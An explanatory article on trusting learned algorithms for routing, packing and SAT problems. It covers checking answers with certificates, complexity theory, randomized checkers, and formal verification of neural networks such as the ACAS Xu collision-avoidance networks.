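# Learned algorithms that people cannot explain: checking their answers and understanding their methods

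## What a learned algorithm is, and three ways to trust one

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to turn an input into an answer. People have designed most algorithms by hand and could usually say what each step was for. With a learned algorithm, people state a goal and a way to score attempts, and a computer finds the procedure by training or automated search. Much of the work on learned algorithms concerns combinatorial problems, which ask for the best arrangement, such as a delivery route or a loading plan, from a finite but huge set. Some learned algorithms run far faster than hand-designed ones and some give better answers, but people often cannot say why they work or on which inputs they will fail.

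### Three example problems

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. Each specific list of cities is an instance of the problem. If four cities lie at the corners of a 3 km by 4 km rectangle, there are only three different tours, few enough for anyone to try them all. The tour around the edge is 14 km long, and the two that cross in the middle are 16 km and 18 km. For 100 cities there are more than 10^155 tours, far too many to try.

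Bin packing is the task of fitting items of given sizes into as few bins as possible. Suppose each bin holds 10 kg and the items weigh 5, 4, 6 and 5 kg. Two bins are enough (5 with 5, 4 with 6). A packer who takes the items in the order listed and puts each into the first bin with room uses three.

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether a logical formula can be made true by a suitable choice of true or false for each variable. An example is

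(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z) and (not x or not z).

The first two parts together force y to be true, the third then forces z to be true, and the fourth forces x to be false. These values satisfy all four parts, so the answer is yes. Adding a fifth part, (x or not y), changes the answer to no. An answer to a SAT problem is either right or wrong.

No known algorithm solves every large instance of any of these problems quickly. So for routes and packings, people often use heuristics, which are rules that usually give good answers but don't guarantee the best one. The simplest heuristic for tours is nearest neighbour, which always goes next to the closest unvisited city.

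### Two ways to learn an algorithm

A learned algorithm can be stored in the weights of a neural network, which are a large collection of adjustable numbers. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) describes a neural solver that plans tours through a set of cities. The network first turns each city's coordinates into a list of 128 numbers, then updates the lists in three rounds so that each also reflects where the other cities are. It then builds a tour one city at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every city from a summary of the whole map, the first city of the tour and the most recent one. A mask sets the probability of visited cities to zero, so every finished tour is feasible, meaning that it satisfies all the constraints, even if it is a very poor tour.

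The weights start out random. For each training map $s$, the program samples a tour $\pi$ from the network's probabilities and measures its length $L(\pi)$. It also measures $b(s)$, the length of the tour that the best earlier version of the network builds on the same map by always taking the most probable city. If the new tour is shorter, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make its choices more probable, and if it is longer, less probable. The rule for the adjustment is a step against the gradient

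$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta|s) = \mathbb{E}\left[(L(\pi) - b(s))\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\pi|s)\right],$$

where $p_\theta(\pi|s)$ is the probability that the network currently gives to that tour. Kool and his co-authors ran this on 1.28 million random maps per round for 100 rounds, which took about two days for maps of 100 cities. Nobody showed the network a correct tour at any point, and nobody wrote down a rule for choosing the next city. Whatever rule there is lies in the weights.

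The other way keeps the algorithm as ordinary source code and has a language model rewrite it. AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) works this way. The user supplies a complete starting program, which may be trivial, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluator, a program that scores candidates. The system then picks a stored program and prompts the language model to edit it, including other earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. It applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the result and stores the new program with its score. Programs with good scores become the starting points for later edits. For bin packing, an evaluator could run each candidate rule on a few hundred lists of items and count the bins.

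The language model can propose nonsense in any round, but the loop still works because nonsense scores badly. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of such work on delivery routes, likewise describes models proposing programs and an external evaluation controlling their quality. The evolved programs can be long. AlphaEvolve changes files of up to hundreds of lines, while its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines.

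Neither procedure requires an explanation of why a candidate scores well. AlphaEvolve can also have a language model score candidates for simplicity, but only if the user requests it.

### A fast network and a warning

Drori, Kates and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of the difficulty in *Learning to Solve Combinatorial Optimization Problems on Real-World Graphs in Linear Time*. They trained a neural solver by reward and compared it with hand-designed methods on 1,000 random maps of 100 cities each. The cost ratio in the table is the length of a method's tours divided by that of the best possible tours, so a ratio of 1.074 is an optimality gap of 7.4 per cent.

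| Method | Time per tour | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neural solver of Drori and colleagues | 1.17 ms | 1.074 |
| Farthest insertion | 8.35 ms | 1.075 |
| Nearest neighbour | 9.35 ms | 1.245 |
| Concorde (exact) | 254.1 ms | 1 |
| LKH | 2,879 ms | 1 |

LKH is a hand-designed heuristic that repeatedly removes a few links from a tour and reconnects the pieces in a shorter way. The network was about 2,460 times faster than LKH, but its tours were 7.4 per cent longer. It was only about seven times faster than farthest insertion, a simple rule that repeatedly takes the city farthest from the current loop and inserts it where it adds the least length. The tours from these two methods were of practically the same quality. Concorde, which finds the optimal tour, took a quarter of a second. A dispatcher planning one route of this size has no reason to prefer the network, though someone who needs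 hundreds of rough tours every second might.

Drori and colleagues wrote that people may struggle to understand algorithms learned in this way, and that this may be a problem in mission-critical applications. They added that "it is generally easy to check the quality of a proposed solution."

How reassuring the second remark is depends on what "quality" means. A program can confirm that a tour is feasible, meaning that it visits each city once, and add up the distances to get its length. These checks do not give the optimality gap, because the gap also depends on the shortest possible length, which the network does not supply. In the four-city example, a program can confirm that a crossing tour is 16 km long, but that calculation does not show that a 14 km tour exists.

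The check is also needed because a learned algorithm's output can break the problem's constraints. For some problems, such as finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all points, Drori and colleagues did not use a mask to prevent this. They instead subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever an output broke the constraints, which makes such outputs rarer but does not rule them out.

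Learned algorithms have improved since then. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested published solvers on 228 travelling-salesman instances of up to 100,000 cities. The best neural solver's tours averaged 1.71 per cent longer than the best known tours, compared with 0.03 per cent for a later version of LKH. Program evolution has gone further by starting from strong hand-built code. *PyVRP+* (2026) used it to improve a leading solver for vehicle routing.

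### Three grounds for trust

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) discusses what people mean when they say they trust a model, which could be faith in its performance, in its robustness or in something else. A user can base trust in a learned algorithm on understanding its method, testing it on many instances, or checking each answer as it arrives.

Someone who understands a method can predict how it will behave on untried inputs. For example, after working through a few maps by hand, most people notice that the nearest neighbour rule leaves stray cities behind and has to make long trips at the end to visit them. They can then predict which maps the rule will handle badly without testing it on them.

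A person can read a method's code without understanding the method. A method is readable if a person can follow each written step. It is interpretable if people understand it well enough to predict what it will do and explain why it performs well. The part about prediction follows Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), who in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They tested this by asking people to assign new images to groups and recording how often they were right and how long they took. A method can fail this kind of test even if it seems clear to its makers.

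The definition has a second half because being able to predict an algorithm's moves is not quite enough to understand it. A patient reader can predict the next move of any short packing rule by working through it on paper, and may still have no idea why the rule uses fewer bins than other rules.

Neural solvers are usually neither readable nor interpretable. Evolved programs are readable source code, but they can still be hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaEvolve* (2025) treats the two properties as one when it lists interpretability among the advantages of human-readable code for a data-centre scheduling rule. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) often had AlphaEvolve evolve search procedures, each with a fixed time budget to improve the best mathematical object found so far. This often produced a chain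 of specialised procedures that were not easy to interpret, though mathematicians could still study the final object.

An algorithm can also be easier to understand if only a small part of it is learned. In *Learning fine-grained search space pruning and heuristics for combinatorial optimization*, Lauri, Dutta and colleagues (2020) looked for the largest groups of mutually connected points in a network. They trained a simple classifier to discard points that were unlikely to matter and left the rest to a conventional solver. On sparse networks, the classifier removed around 99 per cent of the points and kept almost all of the largest groups. It was simple enough for the researchers to see which feature of a point mattered most, and they used that finding to design a new heuristic by hand. However, the method can miss the best answer, because the classifier may discard a point that belongs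 to it.

Testing requires no insight into the method, but the results hold only for instances like those in the test. Ba and colleagues took neural solvers trained on maps with evenly scattered cities and tested them on maps from real geography, chip design and other sources. Such a difference between the instances an algorithm trained on and those it is used on is called a distribution shift. On maps of under 1,000 cities, the tours from one solver, LEHD, averaged 4.85 per cent longer than the best known. On maps of 10,000 cities or more, they averaged 49 per cent longer, and LEHD completed only 11 of the 50 maps. Tours from the nearest neighbour heuristic stayed 25 to 27 per cent longer than the best known at every size.

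Checking each answer does not depend on future instances resembling past ones. It can also catch failures that an average hides. On ten larger benchmark maps, the network of Drori and colleagues produced tours 9.5 per cent too long on average, but on one map of 439 cities its tour was 18 per cent too long. On that map, 2-opt, a simple hand-designed method, came within 4.3 per cent of the optimum. A user who ran both and compared the lengths would have rejected the network's tour without knowing the optimum or anything about the network. Each check gives assurance about only one answer. The next may be worse, and if an answer fails, something else has to produce a replacement in time.

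### What an audit has to establish

Suppose a hospital or a power company wants to rely on a learned algorithm. Ba and colleagues score solvers on effectiveness, efficiency and reliability, and Lauri and colleagues list what remains unclear about a learned heuristic that nobody can interpret. Between them they suggest most of what an auditor would have to establish:

1. Every answer that takes effect is feasible. A checker can confirm this one answer at a time, provided that someone has written the constraints down correctly.
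2. The answers are good enough, in the worst cases that matter as well as on average. The comparison has to be with a strong hand-designed method. Ba and colleagues found that many claims of superiority came from weak opponents or from settings that put the opponents at a disadvantage.
3. The algorithm finishes. In the same survey a solver failed if it ran out of memory, exceeded ten hours on one instance or returned a tour more than twice as long as the best known, and only a few neural solvers got through every instance.
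4. The algorithm still works after the problem changes. Lauri and colleagues point out that in industry the first statement of a problem is rarely enough, and people keep discovering constraints and adding them. Whether a learned model will cope with a new constraint, or with slightly different data, is unclear in advance.
5. A fallback exists for the moment when an answer fails its check or does not arrive.

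Checking covers the first point well, and testing can cover much of the second and third. Understanding matters most for the fourth, because nobody can test on next year's instances, and an auditor who cannot say why the method works has little basis for predicting when it will fail. After the problem changes, a checker will still reject infeasible answers if someone has added the new constraint to it, but it won't catch feasible answers that have become worse than necessary unless it can compare their cost with that of a second method's answers or with a bound on the optimum.

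## Theory: when an answer is easier to check than to find

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the size of the input. It gives an exact meaning to the remark by Drori and colleagues that proposed solutions are easy to check, and shows when the remark is false.

### P, NP and coNP

The theory is simplest for yes-or-no questions, so "find the shortest tour" becomes "is there a tour of at most 15 km?" An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of $n$ objects grows no faster than $n^k$ for some fixed number $k$. Trying every tour takes more than polynomial time. Going from 100 cities to 101 multiplies the number of tours by 100, and adding one more city multiplies it by 101.

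The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is a bigger class, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes as the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Written out, a problem is in NP if it has a polynomial-time checker $V$ such that, for every instance $x$,

$$x \text{ is a yes-instance} \iff V(x,w) \text{ accepts some } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|).$$

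Here $|x|$ is the length of the input and $p$ is a fixed polynomial. The string $w$ is a certificate, extra data that lets a simple program confirm the answer. For the question about a 15 km tour, the certificate is a tour of at most that length, which a program can check in one pass through the cities. For SAT, it is a list of true and false values that makes the formula true. If the correct answer is "no", the checker rejects every $w$.

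The definition does not depend on where $w$ comes from. The checker does the same computation whether a person guessed $w$ or a neural network produced it for reasons nobody can explain.

The definition of NP covers only "yes" answers. If a solver reports that no tour of at most 13 km exists, there is no tour to serve as a certificate. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is this formula false for every choice of values?" is in coNP, because a single choice that makes the formula true proves that the answer is no. Every problem in P belongs to both NP and coNP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the instance itself.

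### Whether finding is really harder

If a problem is in NP, its "yes" answers are quick to check. NP includes every problem in P, and answers to those are also quick to find. Saying that some answers in NP are harder to find than to check amounts to saying that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. Researchers have worked on the question since 1971, and Quanta Magazine reported on 3 December 2026 that it was still open.

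If P and NP were equal, there would be a fast method for deciding whether a SAT formula has a solution, and a program could use it to find one. The program would set a variable $x$ to true, check whether the rest of the formula still has a solution, switch $x$ to false if it does not, and go on to the next variable. Fast methods for tours and packings would follow, because the yes-or-no versions of SAT, the travelling salesman problem and bin packing are all NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP.

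Most researchers expect that P and NP differ. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that his confidence in this had fallen from 97 to 95 per cent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then risen to 96 when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time to solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables in each part of the formula, must grow exponentially with the number of variables $n$. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gave an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$.

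The claimed refutation makes no practical difference to solving formulas. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version of the algorithm improves on trying every possibility only at $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer, the algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search. Similarly, Basu and Sabin (2026) write in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that even a proof that P equals NP might not provide a shortcut fast enough to use. A proof that they differ would not show how hard any particular delivery round is to plan, because the classes describe how the time needed for the worst cases grows with the size of the input. Concorde, for example, needed only a quarter of a second to find the best tour of 100 cities.

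A new idea can also close the gap between checking an answer and finding it. The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all points of a network. In 1992 Brandon Dixon, Monika Rauch and Robert Tarjan published a way to check a proposed tree in time proportional to the size of the network. It confirms, for each link left out, that no link on the tree's path between the same two points has a greater weight. Finding the tree that quickly required random choices until November 2026, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that needs none. Aaronson quotes them as saying that AI generated the main ideas and that they then verified and simplified the result.

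### Proving that nothing better exists

A dispatcher with a 14 km tour may want proof that no shorter one exists. A list of all tours with their lengths would prove it, but even 100 stops allow too many tours to list. Nobody knows a type of certificate that is short for every map. If one existed, and a computer could check it in polynomial time, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most researchers doubt that they are the same, but nobody has proved that they differ. Such a proof would also show that P and NP differ, which is itself an open problem.

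Many individual instances have a short certificate of optimality, usually a proof that every feasible answer has an objective value of at least some number, called a lower bound. An answer whose value equals this bound is optimal.

Suppose each bin holds 150 kg and there are four items of 60 kg. Together the items weigh 240 kg, and 240/150 is 1.6, so any packing uses at least two bins. Putting two items, or 120 kg, in each bin uses two bins. The packing and the division together prove that two bins is the fewest possible.

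Three items of 80 kg also weigh 240 kg, so the division again gives a bound of two bins. But any two of them weigh 160 kg, which is too much for one bin, so the best packing uses three. A checker that used only the total-weight bound could not confirm that a three-bin packing is optimal. It would need a different certificate, a list of three items that each weigh more than half a bin's capacity.

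Both arguments fail for five items of 60 kg. The total is 300 kg, which two bins could hold if the items could be split, and no item weighs more than half a bin's capacity. But three items weigh 180 kg, which is too much for one bin, so each bin holds at most two items and the packer needs three bins.

### Linear programming as a source of bounds

All three bounds come from one method. It gives each item $i$ a number of points $y_i \ge 0$, chosen so that any set of items that fits into one bin has at most 1 point in total. Then $k$ bins can hold at most $k$ points, so the number of bins must be at least $\sum_i y_i$, rounded up.

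| Items | Points per item | Why no bin holds more than 1 point | Total points | Bins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 60 kg | 60/150 = 0.4 | A bin holds at most 150 kg | 1.6 | 2 |
| Three of 80 kg | 1 | Two items do not fit | 3 | 3 |
| Five of 60 kg | 0.5 | Three items do not fit | 2.5 | 3 |

The points are an example of linear-programming duality. A linear program asks for numbers $x \ge 0$ that minimise a cost $c \cdot x$ while satisfying a list of inequalities $Ax \ge b$. Anyone who can produce numbers $y \ge 0$ with $A^{T}y \le c$ has a lower bound on that cost, because every feasible $x$ satisfies

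$$b \cdot y \;\le\; (Ax)\cdot y \;=\; x \cdot (A^{T}y) \;\le\; c \cdot x.$$

In bin packing, each entry of $x$ counts the bins that contain one particular set of items, the inequalities require every item to be in some bin, and $y$ holds the points. A checker only has to confirm the conditions on $y$ and add up the points. Whenever a linear program has a lowest cost, some $y$ gives a bound exactly equal to it.

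Packings and tours are harder because their answers have to be whole numbers. A linear program can use half a bin, so its minimum for the five 60 kg items is 2.5 bins. Rounding up gives the correct minimum of 3. In other instances the best whole-number answer is further above the fractional one, and a solver has to split the problem into cases and prove a bound for each. The number of cases, and with it the size of the certificate, can grow exponentially with the size of the instance.

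Duality also proves that the tour around the edge is optimal in the example of four cities at the corners of a 3 km by 4 km rectangle. Suppose each city is at the center of a disc with a radius of 1.5 km. The discs touch along the short sides but do not overlap. Any tour must travel at least 1.5 km from the edge of each disc to its city and another 1.5 km to leave, so it covers at least 12 km inside the four discs. A strip 1 km wide separates the two discs at one end of the rectangle from the two at the other. Any tour must cross it at least twice, which adds at least 2 km. Every tour is therefore at least 14 km long, which is the length of the tour around the edge. Michael Jünger and William Pulleyblank showed in the 1990s how such discs and strips correspond to the numbers $y$ in a linear program for tours.

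A bound is useful even if no answer meets it. Suppose a neural solver returns one of the 16 km crossing tours. The discs alone prove that it is at most a third longer than necessary, and the discs with the strip prove that it is at most 14.3 per cent longer. A separate program can compute the bound, so the network does not have to supply it. David Johnson, Lyle McGeoch and Edward Rothberg found in 1996 that the standard linear-programming bound for tours usually lies less than 1 per cent below the optimum on random maps. With this bound, a user of the network of Drori and colleagues could calculate an upper limit on how much longer a typical tour is than the shortest one, without finding the shortest one. That limit would be only slightly above the true value. However, computing the bound takes longer than the network's one millisecond, so a user who chose the network for its speed would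 lose much of that advantage.

### When a formula has no solution

In SAT, the difficult claim is that a formula has no solution. A list of values that satisfies a formula takes one pass to check. To show that no such list exists, a solver needs a proof, and the classic proof system for the purpose is resolution. It has a single rule: from "x or A" and "not x or B", conclude "A or B". Here is the formula from the earlier example, with the fifth part that makes it unsatisfiable:

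(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z) and (not x or not z) and (x or not y).

Five steps refute it:

1. (x or y) and (not x or y) give y.
2. y and (not y or z) give z.
3. z and (not x or not z) give not x.
4. y and (x or not y) give x.
5. x and not x contradict each other.

A checker can confirm each line of the proof without knowing how the solver chose it, but the proof can be very long. Suppose there are $n+1$ of the 80 kg items and $n$ bins, and a formula states that every item is in some bin and no two items share one. The formula has no solution, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of even the shortest resolution proof of this grows exponentially with $n$. A person sees immediately that there are more items than bins, but resolution has no rule for counting.

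A proof that uses inequalities can show that a problem has no solution. Gocht (2022), in *Certifying Correctness for Combinatorial Algorithms*, gives the example of two countries that together have to vaccinate 12 million people in three months but receive only 3 million doses a month. If $a$ and $b$ are the countries' monthly vaccinations in millions, the requirements are $3(a+b) \ge 12$ and $a+b \le 3$. Dividing the first by 3 gives $a+b \ge 4$, and adding the second gives the contradiction $0 \ge 1$. The certificate only has to list these two steps.

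The same steps work for the 80 kg items. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if item $i$ is in bin $j$ and 0 otherwise. The capacity of bin $j$ requires $80\sum_i x_{ij} \le 150$. Dividing by 80 gives $\sum_i x_{ij} \le 1.875$, and since the sum is a whole number, it is at most 1. Adding these limits over all the bins allows at most $n$ items, but the other constraints require $n+1$. The proof needs about one line per item and one per bin, so its length grows only in proportion to $n$.

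How short a certificate can be therefore depends on which steps the checker accepts. In the seminar report *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, Bjørner, Heule and colleagues (2026) describe a conflict between short proofs and simple checkers. Powerful steps keep proofs short, but the checker should be simple enough for its programmers to be confident it is correct. For example, some constraint solvers output reasons for their conclusions that are too expressive for a simple checker to verify efficiently. Nobody has found a format with a fast checker that guarantees short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. Such a format would make NP and coNP equal.

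### Algorithms that deliver their own certificates

The 2011 survey *Certifying algorithms*, by Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer, sets out the design principle of certifying algorithms, which return a certificate with every answer. A simple checker uses the input, the answer and the certificate to confirm that the answer is correct.

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a class can be divided between two buses so that no two rivals travel together. If it can, the certificate is the division. If it cannot, the certificate is a ring of rivals with an odd number of members, such as Ann, Ben and Cara, who are all rivals of one another. Neighbours in the ring have to be on different buses, so the buses would have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number. An algorithm can assign pupils one by one, always putting a pupil's rivals on the other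 bus. It either finishes the division or reaches a conflict that reveals such a ring, so it produces a short certificate for either answer with little extra work.

Bjørner and colleagues explain why the principle matters even for conventional software. The best solvers for scheduling and planning problems sometimes return solutions that break the constraints, or wrongly report that an answer is optimal. Testing can reveal such faults but cannot show that none remain, and the solvers are too complicated to prove correct as a whole. A certificate avoids this difficulty because it only has to prove that one answer is correct. If the checker accepts it, the answer is right even if the solver has bugs that would make other answers wrong. The check can also catch errors from a faulty compiler or failing hardware, which a proof about the solver's source code would miss. Other people can repeat the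 check years later without access to the solver.

All of this also applies to a learned algorithm, except that the learned algorithm may be unable to provide a certificate. A tour is enough to show its own feasibility, but a network that picks cities by probability does not derive any inequalities along the way, so another program has to certify that the tour is optimal or nearly optimal. Conventional solvers can record the steps of their reasoning, a practice known as proof logging.

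### Checks that use random choices

In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a way to check programs that produce no certificates. Their checker takes a program and one input, and may also run the program on other inputs it chooses. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must accept. If the program's answer on the given input is wrong, the checker must reject with high probability.

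One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the names of their points. If the program answers "yes", the checker can use it to find the renaming. If it answers "no", the checker picks G or H at random, shuffles the names in that network and asks the program whether the result matches G. A correct program will answer "yes" whenever the checker picked G and "no" whenever it picked H. But if the original "no" was wrong, G and H are the same network, and the program cannot tell which one was shuffled. It then has at most an even chance of giving the expected answer in each round, and a chance below one in a million of doing so in 20 rounds in a row. The checker never looks inside the program, so it would work equally well on a neural network.

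Rūsiņš Freivalds had published an even simpler random check in the 1970s. Suppose a program claims that $C$ is the product of two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$. The checker picks a column $r$ of $n$ random zeros and ones, computes $Br$, multiplies the result by $A$, and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is correct, the two always agree.

For example, let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

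The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $r=(0,1)$, the checker gets $Br=(6,8)$ and $A(Br)=(22,50)$, but $Cr=(22,51)$, so it rejects. It also rejects with $r=(1,1)$, where it compares $(41,93)$ with $(41,94)$. With $r=(1,0)$ or $r=(0,0)$, the wrong column of $C$ is multiplied by zero, so the checker misses the error. It catches this error for two of the four possible choices of $r$.

Each trial misses any error with probability at most one half. Let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, some entry $d_{ij}$ of $D$ is not zero. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ equals $d_{ij}r_j$ plus terms that do not depend on $r_j$, so whatever the other random digits are, at most one of the two values of $r_j$ can make this entry zero. Twenty independent trials all miss the error with probability below one in a million.

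This probability comes from the checker's own random digits, so it holds for every wrong $C$, even one designed to pass the check, as long as the checker draws $r$ after receiving $C$. A benchmark score provides no comparable guarantee. The argument assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, the checker has to allow small differences and could miss a small error.

The check also takes little computation. Since $r$ contains only zeros and ones, computing $Br$ and $Cr$ takes only additions, and one trial needs $n^2$ multiplications. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 trials take 20 million multiplications, while finding the product by the schoolbook method takes a billion. Faster methods need fewer, but Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes OpenAI's proof from November 2026 that multiplying two such $n \times n$ matrices takes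 at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. Since $n^{9/4}$ grows faster than $n^2$, checking a large enough product is easier than finding it, whether or not P and NP differ.

### Proofs that a computer accepted before people understood them

In mathematics, people have accepted some answers because they passed a check, before understanding them. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture limits how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the start-up's AI research system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, the experts Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) say that they then received the proof and worked to understand it. Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris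 Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it, both because of the Lean certificate and because those experts had gone through it. For other results, people have had to rely more on the certificate. When OpenAI released 372 results in October 2026, Aaronson judged in *Shtetl-Optimized* that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. Only some of the results came with Lean certificates, and Maier reports that OpenAI later withdrew three that did not, after a sign error came to light. A Lean certificate guarantees that a formal statement is true, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement means the same as its plain-language version, as Maier (2026) points out in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

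## Theory: proving a learned method right for every input

A check covers only one answer, so a dispatcher may find out that tomorrow's tour is unusable when the lorry is already waiting. Certifying the method would avoid this. It means proving, before anyone relies on a learned algorithm $f$, that

$$\varphi(x, f(x)) \text{ holds for every input } x \text{ in } X,$$

where $\varphi$ is the property that matters (for example, that the tour visits each city once) and $X$ is the set of inputs that may occur. Checking one answer means testing $\varphi$ for a single $x$. Certifying the method covers all of $X$ at once, and it is usually much harder.

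### No tool can judge every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a general tool for deciding whether a program is right for every input. The theorem applies to any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

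Suppose a tool could always tell whether a bin-packing program returns a feasible packing for every list of items. To find out whether an unrelated program P ever stops on an input $x$, someone could write a packing program that first runs P on $x$, ignores the result, and then puts each item in its own bin. This program returns a feasible packing for every list if P stops on $x$, and never returns anything if P runs forever. Checking it with the tool would therefore show whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs and inputs, so the tool cannot exist.

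The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. It also does not apply to programs that always stop within a fixed time and have a finite set of possible inputs, since a tool could in principle try every input. Trying every input is rarely practical, however. With 100 items that each weigh a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 150, there are more than 10^217 lists to try.

### Why neural networks are hard to verify

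A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations on every input, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it either. Many networks are built from ReLU nodes. Each node adds up weighted values from the previous layer, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we fix which nodes output their sums, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find its largest and smallest outputs. But 300 nodes allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

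In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that this difficulty is probably unavoidable. The question they studied is whether some input within given linear limits leads to an output within given linear limits. If the limits describe a forbidden output, a "yes" means that the network can misbehave. They proved the problem NP-complete by turning SAT formulas into networks. The part "x or y" becomes

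$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x - y),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the two variables is 1, and 0 if both are 0. For "not x", the network uses $1-x$. It then adds up the values of all the parts. For the five-part formula from the earlier example, the sum reaches 5 only if all five parts are true, so a tool that could say whether 5 is a possible output would also solve the formula.

The inputs still have to be restricted to 0 or 1. If x, y and z are all one half, every part of that formula has the value 1 and the sum is 5, although the formula has no solution. Adding the output $x - \max(0, 2x-1)$ and requiring it to be zero can prevent this, because the expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The version of this step that Katz and colleagues published fails because every value between 0 and 1 satisfies it. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired the proof in 2021, so the result still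 holds.

An input that makes a network misbehave is a short certificate that the network can misbehave, since anyone can check it by running the network on that input. Safety engineers want to establish that the network never misbehaves, but no such certificate is known for that claim.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers for one large family of NP-hard problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. Tools that verify networks have also improved, and most of the strongest combine rough bounds with splitting the problem into cases.

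Suppose a network takes one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, and a user wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each of the two nodes has a value between 0 and 1, so a rough upper bound on the output is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. A verification tool then splits the inputs at zero. If $x$ is positive or zero, the second node outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first node outputs 0 and the total is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so one split proves the property for infinitely many values of $x$. Larger networks need more splits, and in the worst case each additional node doubles the number of cases.

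### The aircraft test case

Katz and colleagues tried their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers worried that it was too large for certified avionics hardware. They replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and uses five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, to score five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

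Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. No number of simulations can rule out a bad answer between the tested points, so Katz and colleagues set out to prove ten properties. One is that the network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions. Their program proved this for all 42 networks they checked. Another property concerns the score for "no turn needed" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program proved it for 41 networks, which took about four and a half days of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

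It also found faults. After advising a weak left turn, one network could give advice that differed from the lookup table even though the aircraft were far apart in height. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the researchers expected retraining to remove it. A different property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The property had been too strict, and nobody knew this until the tool produced counterexamples.

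Katz and colleagues acknowledged that the program could not guarantee its conclusions because it used rounded arithmetic. They also proved only properties of the advice. Proving that aircraft following the advice avoid collisions would also require a model of how the aircraft move.

### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare verification tools in a yearly competition. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a correct one earns. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest among eight teams. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a tool that computes bounds on graphics processors and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. It won again in 2026, against twelve other tools.

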